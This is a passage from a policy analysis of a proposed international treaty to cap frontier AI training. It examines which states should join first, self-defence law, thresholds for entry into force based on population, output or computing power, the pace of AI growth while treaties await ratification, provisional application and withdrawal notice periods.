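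The plan's order of joining most resembles that of the landmine convention. But that convention helped its members even if their rivals stayed out. A middle power that gives up advanced AI gains little protection against superintelligence built elsewhere, so this coalition needs to change the superpowers' behaviour, which the landmine campaign did not need to do. The plan's penalties are meant to make up for that difference, but the landmine convention offers no evidence on whether they would work.

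### Claims of self-defence

Both the MIRI draft and the middle-power plan allow force as a last resort. The middle-power plan treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would entitle members to defend themselves in extreme cases. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act before an attack. Except in emergencies, a member would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or bomb its buildings. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these as "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations".

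Current international law gives this position little support. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and the main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. A country that trains an AI system, however recklessly, is not attacking anyone and may not intend any harm.

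The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Those strikes show that powerful states will use force in this way, but they don't show that the law permits it.

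A new treaty could not settle the matter, because duties under the Charter override those in other treaties and an agreement cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, as the MIRI draft provides, but if they bombed a non-member's data centre, that state could still treat the bombing as an unlawful attack.

Which countries join first affects how members could lawfully use force. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would veto a Security Council resolution authorising force against a third country's project. They would still need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. If a coalition of middle powers wanted to act against the United States or China, the target would certainly veto the resolution, and the coalition would have to rely on a disputed claim of self-defence.

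Supporters could answer that the Charter's drafters never imagined a technology that could kill everyone without an attack, and that the law should change. That is a reasonable proposal, but the new law would need broad acceptance. The trade penalties are legally much safer, because states may generally choose what to sell and trade agreements contain national security exceptions.

### States that meet a standard first

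A coalition could also admit states based on what they do, without deciding in advance which should lead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind. In a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and others, a new international organisation would certify states that enforce agreed safety standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

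This rule affects who should join first for the same reason as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game with retaliation. Suppose certified states account for 40% of a country's AI trade and uncertified states for 60%. By joining, the country would regain the 40% but lose the 60%, so it does better by staying out. If a large partner with 15% of the trade joined first, the shares would become 55% and 45%, and the country would gain by following, provided that meeting the standard costs less than the net gain from trade. Supporters should therefore begin with large markets that trade heavily with each other.

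The European Union is an obvious candidate to join first, since its AI Act already bars systems that break its rules from the European market. But if it joined without the United States, it would have to restrict the American AI services that many European companies use. Scholefield and colleagues expect other countries to have a powerful incentive to join such an agreement if leading countries such as the United States and China adopt it. Certification may therefore be better at bringing in other countries after the leaders have joined than at bringing in the leaders.

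A more technical objection is that nobody can yet certify that an AI system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify safety. Under Trager's plan, however, the certificate would cover how well a state enforces the standards, which inspectors can check more easily, although a certified state could still allow a dangerous system by mistake.

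The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent, because its trade limits also depended on whether a country followed the rules. But the United States joined the protocol early, and AI services are much harder to replace than CFCs. Customs inspections also can't detect AI services, because they aren't physical goods.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train systems above a set level of computing power only under close oversight. Public AI safety institutes would examine each system during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Unlike the MIRI draft, this treaty would not ban training above a fixed size, so a leading state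 would give up less by joining.

The review discusses three incentives for states to join:

- **Joint research.** Members could pool money and talent in an international laboratory. Some other proposals would let only such a laboratory build the most powerful systems. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption of this kind, which makes the laboratory safer but also less attractive to join.
- **Shared benefits.** Members could give AI technology and resources to countries that are not at the frontier. Leading countries might also like this, because it could win their companies new customers.
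- **Trade.** Members could restrict AI trade with outsiders, as in Trager's plan. The review cites research that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising of these. Both would appeal most to countries that need AI from abroad, and less to the United States and China, which Scholefield and colleagues think must join for the treaty to be effective. The main incentive for those two would be a lower risk of disaster, but Aarne and Petrie's inequality suggests that this may not be enough for whichever country is ahead.

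The Chemical Weapons Convention is the past treaty most similar to a frontier AI agreement. It gives all its members the same basic duties, allows inspections at short notice and restricts trade with non-members. As with an AI agreement, its supporters most wanted two particular countries to join.

Scholefield and colleagues suspect that governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to start reporting incidents now. If they are right, which countries join first may depend more on an accident than on any plan. A disaster in a middle power might persuade that country and its neighbours to join, but not the superpowers. A disaster in the United States or China could make the leading state much more willing to join.

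## Setting the threshold and timetable for a frontier AI agreement

Once supporters have chosen the first members of an AI treaty, they need a rule for entry into force that those members can satisfy even if other governments want the treaty to fail. The treaty must also take effect before AI has outgrown the treaty's limits. Four kinds of rule are possible, each requiring ratification by a different set of states: a minimum number of states, states with minimum shares of the world's output and population, states with a minimum share of AI computing power, or a list of named states.

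### A count of states

If a treaty needed 60 ratifications, no single government could block it, but it could take effect without any state that develops frontier AI. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, needed 50 and took effect in December 2014 without ratification by the United States, China or Russia (Liljas 2014, *Global Arms Treaty Comes Into Force on Christmas Eve*).

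A threshold based on the number of ratifications suits a treaty on reporting AI incidents, because members gain from one another's information whoever else joins. It suits a cap on training much less well, because the cap could take effect among sixty states that have no frontier developers and were not doing the training it restricts.

Negotiators can require more than a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty takes effect. The United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) is drafting the statute of a centre to advise governments on investment disputes. Its paper *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* describes two requirements, a minimum number of members and a minimum total of financial contributions, and raises the possibility of also requiring some members from each group of countries. An AI treaty with its own inspectors could use a similar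 financial test, so that it would not take effect until there was enough money to pay them.

### 20% of output and population

The middle-power plan would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would need a combined output of about $23.7 trillion, based on the World Bank's 2025 world figure of $118.35 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product for World*), and a combined population of about 1.63 billion, based on the United Nations' mid-2024 estimates.

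The sample coalitions below start with eight rich states: Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and Australia. The six populous states are Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Their populations appear in *Top 10 Most Populated Countries in the World 2026*. The output shares are approximate because the national figures come from slightly different years.

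| Coalition | Share of output | Share of population | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rich states | 22% | 6% | No |
| Six populous states | 4% | 16% | No |
| Eight rich states and India | 25% | 24% | Yes |
| Eight rich states and six populous states | 26% | 22% | Yes |

A coalition can therefore pass the population test without India or China, but only if it is broad. About 60% of the world's people live outside India, China and the United States, and a third of them would have to live in member states. If Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil left the last coalition, its share would fall below 20%. Mexico, the Philippines or Egypt could replace any one of them, so none would have a veto while those three remained undecided. India would not have a veto either, but it could ask for major concessions in return for joining because it could replace six other governments.

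The treaty would have to specify whose statistics to use and for which year. Without Bangladesh, the fourteen-state coalition would meet the population threshold by less than a million people on the mid-2024 estimates. The choice of output measure also matters, because the eight rich states' share of output is only about 16% when adjusted for differences in local prices.

A larger weakness is that neither test measures control over AI. The fourteen states could satisfy both while most of the world's AI chips remained in the United States.

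### A share of AI computing power

Computing power is closer to what a cap on training would limit. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

| States that refuse to ratify | Largest share the others can reach |
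|---|---|
| China | 90% |
| United States | 28% |
| Both | 18% |

On these figures, any threshold above 28% gives the United States a veto. With a threshold between 18% and 28%, China could block the treaty if the United States refused to join, as Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol. Only a threshold of 18% or less could be met without either country, and even a threshold of 15% would require ratification by states with five-sixths of the remaining computing power.

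A computing threshold is also a clumsier way to ensure that China joins than naming it as a required party. The threshold would have to exceed 90%, and then other states with more than 10% between them could block the treaty.

Other estimates move the line at which the United States gains a veto, though not very far:

| What the estimate measures | American share | American veto if the threshold is above |
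|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | 28% |
| Power capacity of AI data centres in 2024 | 67% | 33% |
| Planned power capacity in 2030 | 73% | 27% |
| Chips owned by five American companies, late 2025 | At least 71% | 29% or less |

The power capacity figures come from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026), and the ownership figure comes from Epoch AI. The 2030 figure depends heavily on a few projects. The four largest planned campuses are all American and account for about a fifth of the world total. If companies built none of them, the American share would be about 66%.

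The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese computing power as a lower bound, because it covers only verified systems and China's data are opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Together, these figures imply that China has about 12% of the world total, or between 9% and 17% depending on how many chips were smuggled.

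Few operators say what their data centres are for. Xie and colleagues found 9,946 data centres but had direct evidence of AI use for only 181 candidate sites. They identified others from features such as dense racks and liquid cooling, and left the rest unresolved. If American companies publish more about their data centres than Chinese ones do, this method will overstate the American share.

Negotiators would also have to decide which country each chip counts towards. A data centre in Ireland that belongs to an American company and serves a German developer could count towards any of the three. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, but notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, the smuggling estimate leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent.

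Still, on every estimate in the table, a threshold below 25% would deny the United States a veto and one above 35% would give it one. Between those figures, whether it had a veto would depend on the measurement rules, so governments would negotiate over them. A fixed table of shares, like Kyoto's, would settle the matter but soon go out of date.

### Named states

A list naming only the United States and China would fit the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the two would run the agreement. Either could then veto it, but in practice either could veto any global cap without such a list.

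Each state added to the list of required ratifiers is another that could block the agreement from entering into force. Suppose each listed state has an 80% chance of ratifying within two years, independently of the others. The chance that they all ratify in that time is 64% for two states and 26% for six. In practice these decisions are not independent, and one superpower's ratification would probably make the other's more likely, but a long list would still be riskier than a short one.

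The best argument for a longer list of required ratifiers is the supply chain. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could be effective without worldwide membership. That is a reason to name the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan is the most important supplier, and Stanford HAI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But Taiwan is harder to name because China would not accept it as a party. Supporters could instead recruit these suppliers without making entry into force depend on them.

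### How much AI changes while a treaty waits

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Developers also need less computing power to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies both rates to the time that earlier treaties took from adoption to entry into force.

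| Treaty | Months | Growth in quarterly chip sales | Growth in what a fixed amount of computing can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 11 | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 21 | 5 times | 7 times |
| Genocide Convention | 25 | 7 times | 10 times |
| High Seas Treaty | 31 | 11 times | 17 times |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 42 | 26 times | 49 times |

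The last column matters most for a cap. Suppose negotiators agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the treaty then took as long to enter into force as the High Seas Treaty did. By then, a developer training at the limit could build a system that would have needed 17 times as much computing power at the treaty's adoption. To allow no more capability than they had intended, the negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10²² operations.

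Neither trend is certain to continue. Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, and the efficiency trend is an average, so it doesn't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

The table also understates how long treaties take, because it leaves out treaties that never took effect and the years of negotiation before adoption. The High Seas Treaty followed nearly two decades of talks, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. Even the fastest treaty in the table took longer than seven months, the lead Finke gives American AI models over Chinese ones.

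Two governments can bring an agreement into force faster than a larger group can. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, and it took effect that October. This favours requiring ratification by a short list of named states if both leaders want the agreement. If either has doubts, the same requirement could delay it indefinitely.

### Hurrying to finish before the limit

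The wait can also change what developers do. Suppose a company plans to train a system in 2028 at a cost of 6, and expects to earn 10 from it. Training the same system in 2027 on older chips would cost 8. Governments then announce a cap that starts in 2028.

| Rule | Train in 2027 | Train in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on new training from 2028 | 2 | Not allowed |
| Ban on training from 2028, and on using systems trained after the announcement | −8 | Not allowed |

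Without a treaty, the company waits until 2028 to train its system. The announced ban makes it train a year earlier, because it can keep using the system once the ban begins. If it could not, it would have no reason to hurry. A similar reason may explain why Chinese chipmakers bought ASML machines before the Dutch export controls began.

The effect on AI could be smaller than in the example, because leading developers are already racing and may have little room to speed up. An announcement would also discourage projects that could not finish in time. Companies can install gas turbines within weeks, but new power lines can take four to eight years, according to Xie and colleagues. Developers might therefore hurry to complete training runs at existing sites while cancelling data centres due to open after the deadline.

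Even a few training runs rushed through before the limit starts could harm the treaty. If one produced a dangerous system, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what others train, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Companies could also buy and hide chips before registration began. A rule that covers systems trained after the announcement would reduce the incentive to rush, but companies would object that the training was legal at the time.

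### Starting some duties early

Provisional application would shorten the wait most, because duties could begin at signature. In the United States, the president can generally apply a treaty provisionally only as far as existing law allows. The United States applied the 1994 seabed mining agreement this way until 1998, and the Senate never approved it. No American law clearly lets a president cap private training runs, so Congress would probably have to act first. In the European Union, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, where national ministers meet, authorise provisional application without waiting for the European Parliament's consent. But member states remain responsible for national security, so any part covering military AI might need their approval too.

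Executive agreements avoid the two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can make some alone, and others with a law that passes both houses by simple majority. An agreement without Congress would be quick to make, but the next president could leave it just as quickly, and it could not by itself place new duties on companies. A 1961 law requires a treaty or further legislation for significant limits on American armaments, a term that might cover military AI. Both houses of Congress passed legislation to approve the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers. The EU has no equivalent shortcut, since the Article 218 procedure applies to any binding agreement, whatever its title.

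Governments can also promise restraint while they wait for ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979 and never ratified it, but both largely kept to its limits until 1986. An American president could restrain government projects without a new law but would have to persuade private companies. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw dangerous general-purpose models from the European market, though a ban on training them would need new legislation. Interim promises would be most useful between the United States and China, because each could stop if the other did. They would do little to prevent a third country from catching up.

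Verification could start before any limits take effect. Governments would register large groups of chips and compare the register with sales and electricity records. Inspectors could then find faults in their methods while mistakes did little harm, though this would not slow AI. The register would also give negotiators better figures for setting a computing threshold. In October 2023, President Biden used an existing law on defence production to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Foreign inspections would require more than an order under existing law. Congress took about 18 months after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass a law on inspections, including warrants for sites whose owners refused entry. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission of the largest models, but it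 would need new rules to admit international inspectors to data centres.

Duties could also grow with membership. A treaty might require reports once 20 states had joined, inspections once members had 20% of the world's AI computing power, and a cap only after the United States and China had ratified. Early members would then risk little. But a state whose ratification triggered a stricter stage would have a reason to delay, and its companies could use that time to rush work before the stricter rules applied. The US Senate could approve all the stages at once if the text set them out. Leaving later limits to the members' decisions would be harder, because a US appeals court held in 2006 that such decisions under the Montreal Protocol were not enforceable law in themselves. In the EU, the Council can settle the Union's position on such decisions without a new vote in Parliament.

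Review dates would let members correct a cap that was too loose or too strict. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He warns that a fixed end date could cause trouble, because developers who expected no extension would prepare to expand as soon as it passed. A yearly review of the cap would better suit the current pace of AI, and members could still use the five-year date to decide whether to continue the agreement. If the treaty provides for an extension, an American president may not need another Senate vote. In 2021, the United States and Russia extended their last strategic arms treaty for five years without a Senate vote. The Council of the EU can authorise negotiators to approve some treaty changes by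 a simplified procedure.

Of these six, verification and interim restraint need the least new law, so they could begin soonest. Neither replaces a binding cap. Provisional application would replace one only where domestic law already allowed governments to enforce a cap.

### The right to leave

A government's willingness to join depends partly on how long it would stay bound after changing its mind. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a government, but there is a 20% chance that an outsider will start to catch up. If that happens, the government will give notice to withdraw and lose 1 for each month it remains bound. With a notice period of four months, the expected loss is 0.8, so the government gains by joining. With twelve months, the expected loss is 2.4, so it stays out. But if every member could leave quickly, each would rely less on the others' restraint, and membership might be worth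 less than 2.

Finke had such an outsider in mind when he based his four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. He assumed that the outsider had enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and was starting to build the data centre. A member that gave notice then would be free of the treaty when construction finished. Under the twelve-month notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the member would remain bound for another eight months, slightly longer than the current American lead over China.

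Four months' notice might not be enough for the remaining members. Finke notes that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. If one member prepared a data centre before giving notice, it could start training when the notice ended, while slower builders were still eight months from finishing. A short notice period therefore favours whichever member can build fastest, probably one of the two leading states.

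Finke would allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would include no withdrawal clause. He points to disputes over earlier clauses of this type. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise its exit. The United States used another to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002.

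The risk would remain without the clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might meet those conditions. Other members could dispute that, especially if the negotiators had discussed the danger beforehand. With a clear clause, everyone would have the same warning.

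The four-month notice period is also based on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If members monitored chips well, they would notice an outsider's preparations earlier and could accept a longer notice period. A treaty could therefore start with four months and lengthen the period once inspections covered most of the world's AI chips. Governments' risk of being trapped would then be lowest when they were deciding whether to join.
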